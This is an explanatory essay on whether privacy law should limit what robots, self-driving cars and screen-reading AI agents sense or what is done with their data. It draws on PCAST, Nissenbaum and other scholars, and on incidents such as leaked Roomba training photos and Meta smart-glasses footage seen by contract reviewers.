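# Limiting what robots, vehicles and AI agents perceive, or limiting what they do with it

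## What counts as perceiving, and what counts as using, in a machine that must sense to act?

A household robot, a self-driving car and a software agent that operates its owner's computer all constantly need information about their surroundings. Much of it concerns people, such as residents, pedestrians or a colleague whose email is open on the screen. Lawmakers and engineers can protect those people through perception limits or use rules. A perception limit is a rule or device, such as a shutter over a camera lens, that restricts what a machine can sense, or in what detail, before anyone decides how to use the information. A use rule, such as a ban on selling the camera's recordings, governs what people and programs may do with information the machine has already sensed.

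Privacy scholars debated these two approaches long before anyone sold household robots, mostly for databases, websites and police cameras. In many of those cases, the organisation could have collected less data. A shop can sell shoes without knowing its customers' dates of birth, but a robot cannot cross a kitchen with its sensors switched off.

### The terms of the argument

Collection, in its everyday sense, means gathering information about a person, as a doorbell camera does when it records a caller's image. Use means doing something with that information, as when a landlord searches the recordings to find out which tenant keeps a dog.

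Notice and consent means telling people what will happen to their information and asking them to agree, as when a phone owner taps "agree" under a map app's terms. In *Big Data and Privacy* (2014), PCAST, the US president's council of science advisers, called this the most widely used way of protecting consumers' privacy and complained that it puts the burden on the individual. Sensing machines add a further difficulty because they also record bystanders, who neither own the machine nor agreed to its terms.

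Data minimisation is the principle that an organisation should handle no more personal data than its purpose requires. A delivery robot follows this principle if it measures its distance from pedestrians with a depth sensor and carries no colour camera. The principle also applies after sensing. In the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection*, it includes storing data for the shortest time possible.

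A purpose limit is a use rule that ties information to the purposes it was gathered for. Under Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. A hospital that films a corridor to spot falls would break such a limit if it used the film to time nurses' breaks. A new purpose can still be lawful if it is close enough to the old one, and the Regulation treats scientific research and archiving in the public interest as compatible.

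### Six stages, and a robot that fetches medicine

"Collection" and "use" are too coarse for a machine that records, interprets and moves in one continuous loop. It is more useful to divide its handling of data into six stages: sensing, inferring, acting, keeping, sending elsewhere and reusing. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for building privacy into every part of a robot's operation, and they give a hypothetical that covers all six stages once the reader fills in the details. A home robot blurs the faces in its camera images. It also often fetches anti-tremor medicine for its owner, and its planning software logs the precise movements involved. Someone reading the log could infer that the owner has Parkinson's disease.

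Sensing turns a machine's surroundings into digital signals. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026), a design framework for human-shaped robots, limits "sensing" to hardware and low-level signal processing, which produce images and distances but no understanding of what they show. In the example, a camera and a depth sensor record the kitchen, and a filter masks the owner's face before the images reach the rest of the software.

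Inferring means drawing conclusions from the signals. The robot's software must do this to recognise the cupboard, pick out the right bottle and work out a path. The errand does not require it to infer an illness from a pattern of fetching, but a person or a program could do so months later. That inference could be wrong, because people take tremor drugs for conditions other than Parkinson's, and a wrong guess may do as much damage as a right one.

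The robot acts when it drives to the cupboard and hands over the bottle, and these actions also give away information. The threats that Fan and colleagues consider include outside observers who never see the robot's sensor data but can watch its behaviour, timing and routes.

Retention means keeping data or inferences after the task that needed them has ended. There are ordinary reasons to do this, such as engineers wanting execution logs to find out why a robot dropped something.

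Sending data elsewhere moves it off the machine, perhaps to a cloud company whose larger model plans the route. The company can then read the data, and so can an insider or intruder who gains access to the company's stored logs and maps.

Reusing data means using it for a purpose other than the original one, which privacy lawyers call secondary use. The manufacturer might train its next model on the fetching sequences, or an insurer might obtain the logs and raise the owner's premium. Raising the premium would be a use event, PCAST's term for the moment when a program acting on data can cause someone an adverse consequence.

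The blur worked as intended at the first stage. The leak came from the record of the robot's own movements, which a camera filter could not obscure because the record did not exist until the robot began to plan and act.

The same stages apply to machines without arms. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and similar systems, describes a stack that runs from sensors at the bottom to cloud services at the top. It also applies this stack to connected self-driving cars, with fleet data and remote diagnostics in the top layer. A screen-reading agent uses screenshots in place of lidar and mouse clicks in place of motors.

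| Stage | Agent that reads a screen to book a train ticket | Car that films the street as it drives |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Takes screenshots of the browser, along with an email open beside it | Records the road, the pavement and the people on it |
| Inferring | Finds the fare and the "buy" button; the email might also reveal why the owner is travelling | Classifies a shape as a pedestrian and predicts a path; the footage might also show who enters a clinic |
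| Acting | Clicks and types | Steers and brakes |
| Keeping | Stores the screenshots in a session history | Stores the footage from before a sudden stop |
| Sending elsewhere | Passes screenshots to the company that runs the model | Uploads clips and fault reports to the manufacturer |
| Reusing | Supplies recorded sessions for training a later model | Supplies fleet footage for training, or for a police inquiry |

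Machines differ in whether they send data before or after drawing inferences from it. An AI agent whose model runs on a company's server has to send a screenshot there before the model can infer anything from it, so a rule against sending would stop the agent as surely as a rule against sensing. The agent also picks up information about bystanders, such as the author of an email in the screenshot, and a vehicle does the same with pedestrians.

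### Three places to put "collection"

Whether the maker of the medicine-fetching robot has collected health data about its owner depends on which stage counts as collection, and official definitions differ on this.

The strictest answer treats sensing itself as collection. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018) concerned devices with which Bavarian police covertly recorded passing number plates, together with place, time and direction of travel, and compared them with police search records. The system immediately deleted any plate that had no match. The lower courts saw no interference with the driver's rights in such cases, and the Constitutional Court had taken the same view in 2008. In 2018 it reversed that view, holding that recording the plate and checking it each interfere with the driver's rights, whatever the result, because the police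 have a specific interest in every car that passes.

The court made an exception for data that a system picks up without targeting anyone, for purely technical reasons, and deletes immediately and without trace. It also distinguished speed cameras, which monitor every car but record a plate only when a driver breaks the limit. The ruling concerns police powers, but its reasoning applies by analogy to household products. Camera frames that a robot overwrites after steering round a visitor look much like the data in the exception, unless the robot has also compared them with a list of known faces.

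For decades, US military intelligence drew the line much later, at roughly the point where information was kept. The Federation of American Scientists noted that, under a 1982 Defense Department regulation, information counted as collected only once an employee had received it for use in official duties, and electronic data only once it had been processed into intelligible form. Intercepting a telephone call therefore did not yet count as collecting it. A training text published by The Intercept (2014) explained that collection officially meant gathering information and taking some deliberate step towards using or retaining it. The Department of Defense (2016) later moved the line earlier, and its revised manual says that collection occurs "upon receipt".

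Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store* defines "collect" for software developers in a third way, as transmitting data off the device so that the developer or its partners can read it for longer than they need to answer the request in real time. An app could therefore analyse camera images on the phone all day, store its conclusions there, and truthfully declare that it collects no data.

Depending on the definition, the robot collects data when its camera singles out a person (the German court), when an engineer decides to use or keep the log (the old Pentagon rule), or when the log reaches a server and stays there (Apple). A ban on collection in the German court's sense could leave the robot unable to fetch anything, while a ban in Apple's sense would let it watch, infer and remember, provided that nothing stayed on anyone else's server. A good part of the dispute over "restricting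 collection" depends on which definition people have in mind, so a scholar who calls such limits unworkable and one who calls them indispensable may each be right about the rule they are picturing.

European data protection law avoids some of this difficulty by using the broader term "processing", which the European Commission explains as any operation on personal data, including collection, recording, storage, use and erasure. Inference does not fit clearly under the older terms, "collection" and "use". PCAST remarked that data analysis is neither, and doubted that regulators could feasibly target an inference that nobody publishes or acts on. In the medicine example, inference is the stage at which a list of movements becomes a diagnosis.

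### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, presents an influential theory that defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, rather than starting from collection or use. A flow is appropriate when it conforms to the legitimate norms of its social context, such as healthcare, education or friendship. Privacy in this sense does not require secrecy, so tenants can tell building owners about their finances without losing privacy. But a friend who passes on the details of someone's troubled marriage has broken a norm.

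A full description of an information flow names the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes). Such conditions include consent, confidentiality, sale, legal compulsion and a judge's warrant. If a description omits one of the five elements, people will make different assumptions about what is missing.

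When a human carer fetches a patient's medicine, the patient is both the subject and the sender of the information, and the carer is the recipient. The information type is a prescription and its timetable, and the transmission principle is confidentiality between patient and carer. If a robot fetches the medicine and uploads its log, the patient is still the subject, but the other four parameters change. The sender is the robot, the recipient is the manufacturer or its cloud provider, the information type is a record of movements, and the transmission principle is whatever terms the owner accepted when unpacking the robot.

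For Nissenbaum, a departure from established norms creates only a presumption against the new flow. Before reaching a verdict, one has to weigh the interests of those affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context itself. Patients who fear that their medical information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the point of healthcare. An owner with the same fear about a robot might stop asking it for medicine. The method also helps with the car. Defenders of cameras in public places often argue that any passer-by could see the same thing, and Nissenbaum replies that the people on film can no longer see who is looking at them.

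The robot's log is still awkward for the theory because it consists largely of coordinates and timings. Nissenbaum concedes that raw data such as mouse clicks, motion-detector signals and bare GPS positions escape privacy norms because they appear to have no meaning. They gain meaning through inference, which she describes as a food chain in which each level of data is derived from the one below. Companies tend to assume that whoever properly holds the lower-level data is entitled to the higher-level data derived from it. Nissenbaum thinks there may be a sound argument for the reverse, in which the strict norms for a diagnosis also apply to the innocuous data that reveal it. The robot's log would then deserve something like the protection of a medical record, at least where a diagnosis can be inferred from it.

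Reuse raises a different problem. In this theory, a flow passes from one party to another, but a manufacturer that keeps the log for repairs and then trains a model on it hasn't passed it to anyone. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on a formal version of the theory, has urged her to add use as a parameter. Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded, because a company can get around conditions on a flow of data by buying the firm that holds the data.

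### Three tests for any limit

Whatever stage a limit addresses, its success depends partly on whether the people who set it can state it precisely, whether anyone can enforce it before the event it should prevent, and whether an outsider can check that it holds.

Precision matters because a program needs a specification. PCAST observed that privacy policies are harder to codify than security policies, arguably because human preferences vary so much. "Mask every face before storing an image" comes close to a specification once someone adds a tolerable error rate, but "use the log only for the owner's benefit" does not. Rules on either side of the dispute can be exact or vague. For example, "delete the log after 24 hours" is an exact rule about keeping data, while "sense no more than necessary" is a vague limit on sensing.

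A lens cover prevents a picture from being taken, whereas many use rules operate after the data exists, through the threat of a penalty. The automated audits that PCAST discussed would mainly detect violations in order to deter and punish them. Engineers have tried to enforce use rules earlier with information-flow labels, which are tags that travel with data and specify where it may go. Timing matters more when the harm is hard to reverse, as when an employer learns of a diagnosis, than when a court can remedy it, for example by ordering an insurer to refund a premium.

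It gets harder for outsiders to check what happens to data as the data move away from the sensor. A visitor can see whether a lens cover is shut but cannot tell whether last month's log went into a training set. The German Federal Constitutional Court faced a version of this problem with covert licence plate readers, and faulted the Bavarian statute partly for not requiring police to document their basis for scanning.

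A limit can do well on all three counts and still apply at the wrong stage. In the medicine example, engineers can specify the face blur fairly exactly, the robot can apply it before storing any images, and an inspector can confirm it by checking the stored images. But someone reading the robot's planning log could still infer that the person has Parkinson's.

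## Why do scholars disagree about restricting collection or use?

The engineers who made the medicine-fetching robot blur faces would have struggled to foresee that someone could infer an illness from its movement log. Advocates of use rules think such surprises make limits on collection futile, since nobody knows in advance which data will turn out to be sensitive. Their opponents think it is safer not to collect the data, because nobody can write rules against all the harmful uses without knowing what the data will reveal.

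The argument was sharpest in the United States in 2013 and 2014. President Obama ordered a review of big data and privacy in January 2014, and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) delivered a technical report for it in May. The council was asked to judge which kinds of policy were technically feasible, and it recommended that policymakers pay more attention to how data is used and less to how it is collected and analyzed. Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft's chief executive, was a member of the council's privacy working group. He had made much the same case that spring in a Foreign Affairs essay, "Privacy Pragmatism", which PCAST cites with approval.

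Some academics had reached a similar position. *Data Protection Principles for the 21st Century* (Cate, Cullen and Mayer-Schönberger, 2014) proposed revising the 1980 privacy guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, to shift responsibility from individuals to the organisations that use their data. Laws modelled on those guidelines usually require consent and data minimisation. Cullen worked for Microsoft, which distributes the report with a summary claiming that notice and consent worsen the privacy risks of big data (Microsoft, 2024).

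### Hidden facts in sensor data

PCAST separates data "born digital", which people or their computers create for a computer to process, from data "born analog", which arise when a sensor picks up something in the physical world. When a web form asks for too much, someone can in principle notice. Sensor data usually contain more than the task requires, and PCAST gives two good reasons for this. Engineers want spare signal so that a device still works in noisy conditions. They also build products from standard parts, so an alarm that only has to recognise a gesture may contain a phone camera.

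Screen-reading agents blur this distinction. An agent that books a train ticket through a railway's programming interface can request only the fare, but one that works from screenshots takes in whatever is on the screen. It collects data much as a camera does in a room, even though the data was all born digital.

Surplus data may contain facts that nobody can see until someone analyses it, perhaps with a method that doesn't exist yet or by combining it with another data set. A household robot's map of the furniture reveals little by itself, but comparing it with last month's map might show that a couple have started sleeping in separate rooms. PCAST concludes that regulators can't reliably sort sensitive data from harmless data at the moment of collection.

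Bedoya and Vladeck (2014), two lawyers at Georgetown University, replied to PCAST in comments to the US Commerce Department. They argue that use limits work only if someone can identify the full range of harmful uses beforehand, and that PCAST itself has explained why nobody can. They add that society is slow to recognise harm to unpopular groups. In 1942 Congress repealed the confidentiality protections of the census, and the Census Bureau sent the War Department block-by-block data on where Japanese Americans lived. The government then interned many of them. The bureau's role came to light only in 2000.

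The census case shows another weakness in use rules: a legislature can repeal them while the data still exists. Confidentiality was a use rule that worked for a time, but the data remained after the rule ended. A legislature that repeals a use rule gets the whole archive at once, but if it repeals a limit on collection, it has to start collecting and wait.

Listing the permitted uses and forbidding all others partly solves the problem of unforeseen uses. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 is a precedent. In *Control use of data to protect privacy*, the computer scientist Susan Landau (2015) explains that the Act does not control the collection of credit information, but essentially limits access to credit and employment decisions and court orders. Tufts Now (2023) reported a later proposal by Landau and Patricia Vargas Leon for the data that phones and networks generate about communications,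 excluding their content. They would allow companies to use this data to investigate fraud, keep services secure and plan for future business needs, with further exceptions for public health emergencies and research in the public interest.

A list like this would suit a robot fairly well. A rule that allows camera images to be used only for navigating, avoiding collisions and diagnosing faults also forbids harmful uses that nobody has thought of. But it forbids unforeseen beneficial uses too, and many advocates of use rules oppose limits on collection because they want to keep those uses possible. Mundie's example was a study in which researchers at Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company, used existing medical records to look for a link between antidepressants in pregnancy and autism. The study was possible only because doctors had recorded the information for other reasons and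 the company had kept it.

Nissenbaum's point that raw signals escape privacy norms causes difficulties for both camps. PCAST is sceptical of limits on collection but makes an exception for explicitly private contexts, such as measuring health data. The medicine-fetching robot's movement log wouldn't qualify, because on its face it contains positions and times. Nissenbaum would consider applying the norms for a diagnosis to the data that reveal it, but someone must first know that the data can reveal it. The approach could protect the robot's log now that researchers have pointed out what it reveals, but not a different log whose meaning someone discovers in five years, unless the manufacturer had deleted that log by then.

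### Can anyone limit collection?

PCAST's second argument is that a regulator deciding whether a data set is safe to collect would have to know what could be learned from it, both alone and in every possible combination with other data sets. A thousand data sets make 499,500 pairs, not counting larger groups. Businesses and governments also use the same records for ordinary purposes, so PCAST expects that regulators could enforce limits on collection and retention only through "severe and economically damaging measures".

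Bedoya and Vladeck reply that collection on this scale is a decision, and often an expensive one. Before a photograph can be used to recognise someone, a company has to generate a "faceprint", a numerical description of the face, and enrol it in a database. A shop that tracks customers through their phones' Wi-Fi signals has to buy equipment to do it. Companies have also made different choices. Facebook enrolled hundreds of millions of users in its face database without asking, while Google made the feature optional on its social network and banned facial recognition apps from Google Glass, its camera-equipped spectacles.

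Privacy regulators in Ireland and Hamburg then made Facebook delete its EU users' faceprints. This is some evidence against PCAST's prediction about enforcement. But deletion was easy to enforce in this case because faceprints were a well-defined class of data, one company held them, and the social network could operate without them.

Nissenbaum disputes the claim that data collection cannot be restricted. In a 2016 lecture covered by The Brown Daily Herald (*NYU professor questions big data collection*), she compared data collection with financial fraud and the drug trade, which governments keep fighting although they are hard to stop. In *Deregulating Collection* (2017), she calls the opposing view "big data exceptionalism" and finds it suspicious that this view fits the dominant companies' business model so well.

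Robots and vehicles strengthen, in one respect, PCAST's claim that restricting collection is infeasible. Bedoya and Vladeck's examples are mostly optional extras, but a delivery robot has to sense pedestrians. It cannot wait for each of them to opt in, and it cannot follow a rule such as "do not sense children" without first sensing enough to tell who is a child.

The distinction between taking a photograph and making a faceprint still applies. A car has to detect pedestrians and predict where they are going, but it does not need to know who they are, so a ban on identifying passers-by would not stop it from braking for them. Of the six stages, such a ban restricts inferring. Under the narrower definitions of collection, it does not limit collection, because the camera records the same light either way.

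Processing data on the device weakens PCAST's argument further. The danger that someone will find latent facts in data, or combine those data with others, lasts only as long as the data exist. If a robot vacuum cleaner overwrites each image after steering round someone's foot, nobody can analyse the image later. Because modern storage spreads copies across many places, PCAST doubted that anyone could be certain of destroying data. But an image that stays in one machine's working memory has no such copies. PCAST's description of big data includes data that a system analyses and discards as they stream in, but its policy advice gives this possibility little weight.

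Agents that rely on a remote model cannot work that way, and a small robot may need a larger computer to plan a difficult task. Discarding data also means losing information that may be needed later. A US National Academies committee that included Landau looked for software alternatives to the bulk collection of telephone records. It found none that would provide the same information, because investigators who identify a suspect today can study last year's calls only if someone kept the records. The committee took no position on whether the collection should continue.

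Car manufacturers face a milder version of this problem. A car can store the last minute of video in a loop and save it only after a crash, which gives investigators most of what they need. The loop is less useful for finding faults that engineers notice only after comparing thousands of uneventful drives. Ben Shahar complains that scholars rarely study the uses of data that privacy law prevents, some of which have great social value. Nissenbaum thinks that advocates of unrestricted collection exaggerate what the public would lose under restrictions. The two claims are hard to test against each other because nobody can count the discoveries that would have come from data that wasn't kept.

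### Does harm begin with use?

PCAST's third argument is that harm arises at use events, when a program works on raw data or the results of analysing them. In PCAST's view, data and programs cause harm only in combination. People run programs to accomplish something, so a use event also gives regulators some evidence of intent, which a stored file does not.

Restricting use suits an insurer's decision better than it suits a robot, which acts on camera data many times a second and could injure someone with any of those actions. If each action counts as a use, a regulator faces millions of uses a day, nearly all of them harmless. To regulate them usefully, the regulator would have to separate uses by purpose, so that steering around a guest counted differently from reporting the guest's visit to an advertiser. Programmers would then have to express that distinction in software, which is harder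 than recording that a program opened a file.

Brookman and Hans, in *Why Collection Matters*, attacked the premise itself. Writing in 2013 at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group, they listed five dangers that arise as soon as a company holds personal data, even if it intends no harmful use:

- Outsiders may break in, or the company may lose the data through poor security.
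- An employee may look up people for private reasons.
- The company may later put the data to a use its customers would object to.
- A government may demand the data.
- People who feel watched may speak and act less freely.

Brookman and Hans argue that internal controls, such as access restrictions and company policies on use, can fully prevent only one of the five risks they discuss, unwanted secondary use, because it is the only one the company decides on. Even that protection may not last, because the company can change its policy, be sold, or go bankrupt and sell its data. Good security makes breaches and snooping less likely but doesn't rule them out, and a company that receives a valid legal order may have to comply.

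Part of the disagreement is about words. A thief who empties a bank account with stolen data has caused a use event in PCAST's sense, and so has a police force that acts on recordings it obtained from a manufacturer. PCAST could therefore say that its approach covers four of the five dangers. But the rule would have to bind the thief and the police, and the manufacturer that gathered the data might never have broken it. Brookman and Hans's argument is strongest here, because use rules restrain only the people who obey them, and some people who get hold of data will not.

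Chilled behaviour fits PCAST's framework least well, because it can occur without anyone using the data. Bedoya and Vladeck give several cases in which customers were angry although no one could point to a financial or physical injury. In one, a company called Euclid tracked shoppers through their phones. It scrambled the data, shared them only as totals, and had strict rules about use. A month after the tracking became widely known, the retailers Nordstrom and Home Depot announced that they would drop it. The case shows that people can object to collection even when strict rules limit how the data are used, although some of the anger may have been about learning of the tracking so late.

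How far the five dangers apply to a robot depends on where its data go. The table compares two household robots with the same camera.

| Danger | Robot that stores video on its maker's servers | Robot that processes video on board and overwrites it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | One intrusion can expose thousands of homes | An intruder has to attack robots individually and finds little stored video, but might watch live |
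| Internal misuse | An employee with access can view customers' homes | Employees have no archive to search |
| Unwanted secondary use | The maker can find new uses for old recordings | The maker can start recording only by changing the software |
| Government access | Authorities can order the maker to hand over past recordings | Authorities can seize the robot, but past images are mostly gone |
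| Chilled behaviour | Guests may feel watched | Guests may feel just as watched, since they cannot tell the two robots apart |

Local processing therefore reduces four of the dangers without limiting what the robot can sense, but does little about the fifth. Brookman and Hans think deletion is almost certainly the most effective internal control. The second robot in effect deletes data within moments of sensing it, so it provides much of the protection they want while still collecting data in the German court's sense. They write that the interest in limiting collection deserves weight but need not always prevail over a company's legitimate interest in the data.

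### Power over the people in the data

Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in a 2014 essay that regulating use alone strengthens whoever already holds the data. The blog post *Data use regulation* (2014) quotes him objecting to Mundie's word "pragmatic". He says the label draws attention away from the technology companies, which designed the products that give off so much data and then decide which responses count as practical. Companies also created the unreadable notices and awkward choices they now cite as proof that consent has failed.

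Hoofnagle also saw a problem with PCAST's decision not to count analysis as a use. A company could infer illnesses, debts and love affairs from its archive without breaking a use rule, as long as it did nothing else with the results. The company would decide how much to find out about people, and outsiders would have a right to intervene only after it acted on what it found.

In *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions*, Schneier (2014), a security writer who recommended the essay, describes the campaign for use-only regulation as lobbying by American business. He suspects that companies expect to loosen use rules gradually once they have the data, whereas a limit on collection would stop them getting the data at all. Mundie and Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, did both sit on PCAST's working group. But a business motive would not make the argument wrong, and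 Landau reached a similar conclusion while working at a university. Schneier's prediction of gradual loosening is more useful than his guess about motives because people can check it against the history of particular databases.

Nissenbaum's objection would stand even if every data holder behaved well. In her 2016 lecture, she described the problem as domination. A company or government that holds extensive data about people has power over them even if it never uses that power, and people are free only if they are not exposed to the arbitrary power of others. Schneier (2016), in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*, connects this to the political philosopher Philip Pettit and the republican idea of liberty. The standard illustration is a slave whose kindly master does not interfere but could at any time, so the slave has to live with that possibility in mind.

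A commenter on Schneier's post objected that a government has the physical means to kidnap its citizens, yet people do not usually call that domination if the law denies it the authority to do so. If domination means the authority to interfere arbitrarily, regulating use could prevent it without any limit on collection. This argument is convincing where an independent body can enforce the rule and the data holder cannot change it, but much less so where the rule is a clause in terms of service that the holder wrote and can revise.

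It matters who holds a machine's data and who can rewrite its rules. A manufacturer with video from a million homes has the kind of power Nissenbaum describes, and so does an employer that keeps the screenshots from its staff's software agents. Storing all of a robot's data locally shifts most of that power from the manufacturer to the owner. An owner who lives alone may welcome this, but a nanny or an elderly parent who lives with the owner may be worse off, because they depend on the person who can replay the day's video.

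A manufacturer can also have power without holding any data. If it can send a software update that makes the robot start uploading video, it is like the master who has not yet interfered. Nissenbaum's reasoning implies that the ability to collect data is already a problem, and that a promise to process images locally solves it only if the manufacturer cannot quietly withdraw the promise. A physical shutter that the resident controls would protect the resident better, at least on a robot that can be idle, but a self-driving car cannot cover its sensors while it moves.

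Nissenbaum objects to exempting collection from judgement altogether, but she does not oppose collection itself. Her theory of contextual integrity allows any flow of information that fits the norms of its context.

### Scholarship on robots

Scholars of robots faced these questions in a different form, because a robot could follow people from room to room and many people would treat it as company. Ryan Calo's "Robots and Privacy", a chapter in the 2012 collection *Robot Ethics*, describes three ways robots affect privacy: they make surveillance easier, give outsiders new access to places such as the home, and have a social meaning that other devices lack.

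Two of the problems Calo raises bear directly on the dispute over collection and use. A camera on wheels can reach places that a fixed camera cannot, and a company or a hacker may see its footage. Calo thinks better law and better engineering can help with both problems.

Social meaning is harder to classify as a problem of collection or use. People tend to react to a human-like machine as if someone were present, so a robot may disturb a person's solitude even if its camera is off, and a limit on perception would not help. People may also confide in the robot, or reveal a lot about themselves by how they treat it. A use rule can restrict what a company does with these confidences, but the robot's friendly manner may already have drawn them out. Calo's chapter therefore supports concern about what happens before use, but also shows that regulating sensors won't deal with all of it.

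Margot Kaminski's "Robots in the Home: What Will We Have Agreed To?" (2015) examines how well American privacy law, which relies heavily on consent and on physical boundaries such as walls, would work for a robot that residents invite inside. Someone who buys a robot to clean the floor has hardly agreed to let it record an argument in the bedroom, but a court might find it hard to say where the agreement stopped, and visitors have agreed to even less. Kaminski is concerned from the moment a robot observes or records, which puts her closer to the critics of PCAST, but her work is mainly about the weakness of consent and does not propose that robots go without sensors.

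She developed a more practical programme with the roboticists Matthew Rueben, William Smart and Cindy Grimm. Their essay "Averting Robot Eyes" (2017) proposes five design principles for home robots. One of them, data minimisation, restricts collection, and two others, purpose specification and use limitation, restrict use. "Honest anthropomorphism" means that a robot's human-like features should not mislead people about its abilities. "Dynamic feedback and participation" means that people should be able to see and influence what the robot is doing as they live with it.

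A robot that closes its eyes while a camera in its chest keeps recording would violate honest anthropomorphism. The harm is that a person undresses in front of it because its eyes are shut. The robot might still comply with a rule on use, and even with a limit on collection if that limit allowed the chest camera.

Kaminski and her co-authors reject the choice PCAST set out between limiting collection and limiting use, which is sensible for a machine whose designers decide both what it senses and what its software may do. Bedoya and Vladeck had also said that lawmakers can have both individual control and use limits, calling the contest between them "something of a straw man". Combining the limits is still difficult, because the principles Kaminski and her co-authors list can conflict, and they give no way to decide how much a robot should see when better sight would prevent a fall.

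### Where the two sides agree

Both camps think notice and consent are inadequate. PCAST sees a kind of market failure when a company offers complicated, take-it-or-leave-it terms to a user who can spare only a few seconds. Landau cites a 2008 study which found that an average person would need 244 hours to read the privacy policies of every website she visited in a year. Bellovin (2018), a computer scientist and former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, called notice and consent "fatally flawed".

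Critics of use-only regulation also object to notice and consent, but for a different reason. Nissenbaum argues that they are procedural, so a company can follow every step and still send information somewhere it should not go. Bedoya and Vladeck come closest to defending consent, since they want people to control what companies collect, but they also call use limits an indispensable backstop. Landau, who favors regulating use, would keep notice for transparency and would keep consent for certain types of data.

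To replace notice and consent, PCAST proposed letting people choose a privacy profile from an organisation they trust and requiring companies to follow it. Mundie's replacement was to wrap personal data in machine-readable rules and verify identities so that software could match each person's data to their preferences. Both ideas work better for customers with accounts than for strangers on a pavement, because a robot would have to identify a passer-by before it could follow their preference for anonymity. Applying one default to everybody would avoid this but ignore individual preferences.

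Both camps also need audits. The automated audits that PCAST wanted would use records of where data came from and what programs did with them. Landau's committee recommended more automated controls on the telephone records held by the National Security Agency. Automation forces people to state rules precisely, which can prevent mistakes. Confusion over the word "archive" once led to improper access to the agency's database. The committee also called for research into how outsiders could audit such systems without harming privacy.

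Limits on collection need checking too. An inspector can quickly confirm that a robot has no microphone, but whether it deletes its video within a second depends on its software, which the next update could change. Brookman and Hans concede that consumers can see little of how companies delete data and may not trust them to do it. The records needed for an audit can themselves be sensitive. A log detailed enough to prove that nobody replayed a particular guest's video may also show that the guest was in the house.

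## What has gone wrong, and which limit would have prevented it?

In 2013 and 2014, scholars on both sides of the dispute mostly had to guess what companies, employees and intruders would do with sensor data. Journalists and regulators have since documented at least eight incidents with robots, cars and camera glasses in enough detail to check some of those guesses. For each incident, one can ask whether a perception limit, a retention limit, a use rule or better security would have prevented the harm, and what the product would have lost as a result.

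The comparison is fair only if we assume each limit works about as well as such limits do in practice. A use rule that everyone obeys prevents all misuse by definition, and so does a face blur that never misses a face.

### Workers who see the pictures

Software that recognises objects usually learns from images that people have labelled by hand. iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, collected images for this purpose in 2020 with development versions of its J7 series, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022). It sent them to Scale AI, which hires people around the world to label images. Workers in Venezuela then shared at least 15 of the images in online groups where they talked about their jobs. The images included a woman on the toilet and a child.

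The people in the pictures were testers and staff whom iRobot had recruited and who had signed agreements, not ordinary customers. According to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), testers accepted that iRobot could use their images for machine learning, and iRobot promised to vet its contractors and bind them to "strict confidentiality". The agreements that testers shared with the magazine did not mention that other people would look at the images. iRobot replied that tests involving labelling had additional terms. It ended its contract with Scale AI after the magazine asked about the pictures, and it notified the people in the 15 images.

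The failure came when iRobot sent the data elsewhere. A rule limited how the images could be used, but it depended on compliance by workers two companies removed from iRobot. A retention limit would have done little, because the workers copied the pictures while they still needed them for labelling. iRobot could have masked people on the robot before uploading the images. This would have removed most of the intimate content, but it would have missed some faces, and the model would have learned less about avoiding feet. iRobot could also have left out the camera. HotHardware notes that Roombas had navigated by infrared for years, but an infrared robot would have had no photographs for learning to recognise objects such as socks.

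Tighter control of the labelling software might have helped too. One tester, who works in IT for a bank, blamed the storage arrangements that let a contractor export the images. Blocking exports would not stop a worker from photographing the screen, but banning phones in the workplace might.

Sama, an outsourcing firm in Kenya, had such a ban. It reviewed images for Meta, which sells camera glasses under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. On 27 February 2026, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses*, two Swedish newspapers published interviews with unnamed Sama workers who had seen wearers undressing, using the toilet and having sex. UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses* does not suggest that the pictures left the building. Security therefore seems to have prevented a leak like the Roomba one, but strangers had still watched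 people in their bedrooms.

UploadVR also explains how the pictures reached reviewers. Photos and videos that wearers take for themselves are not sent for review. But when a wearer asks Meta's AI assistant about something in view, the glasses capture an image, and contractors rate a portion of the assistant's answers. At first the wearer had to say "look and tell me", which was in effect a modest limit on perception. In late 2024 Meta removed that limit for convenience and let the assistant determine whether a question needed a picture. This made the feature more natural to use, but it also made accidental pictures far more likely when the glasses misheard their wake phrase.

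Meta says it gets clear consent for human review. Fortune (2026) reported that the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training, but UploadVR wrote that users of the assistant had no way to opt out. Both accounts may be true if people had to accept the terms to use the assistant. The wearer's consent does not cover everyone else in the room. A BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline mentions a man whose glasses kept recording in a bedroom and filmed a woman, apparently his wife, undressing. Meta said it blurred faces before review, but workers said the filter missed some.

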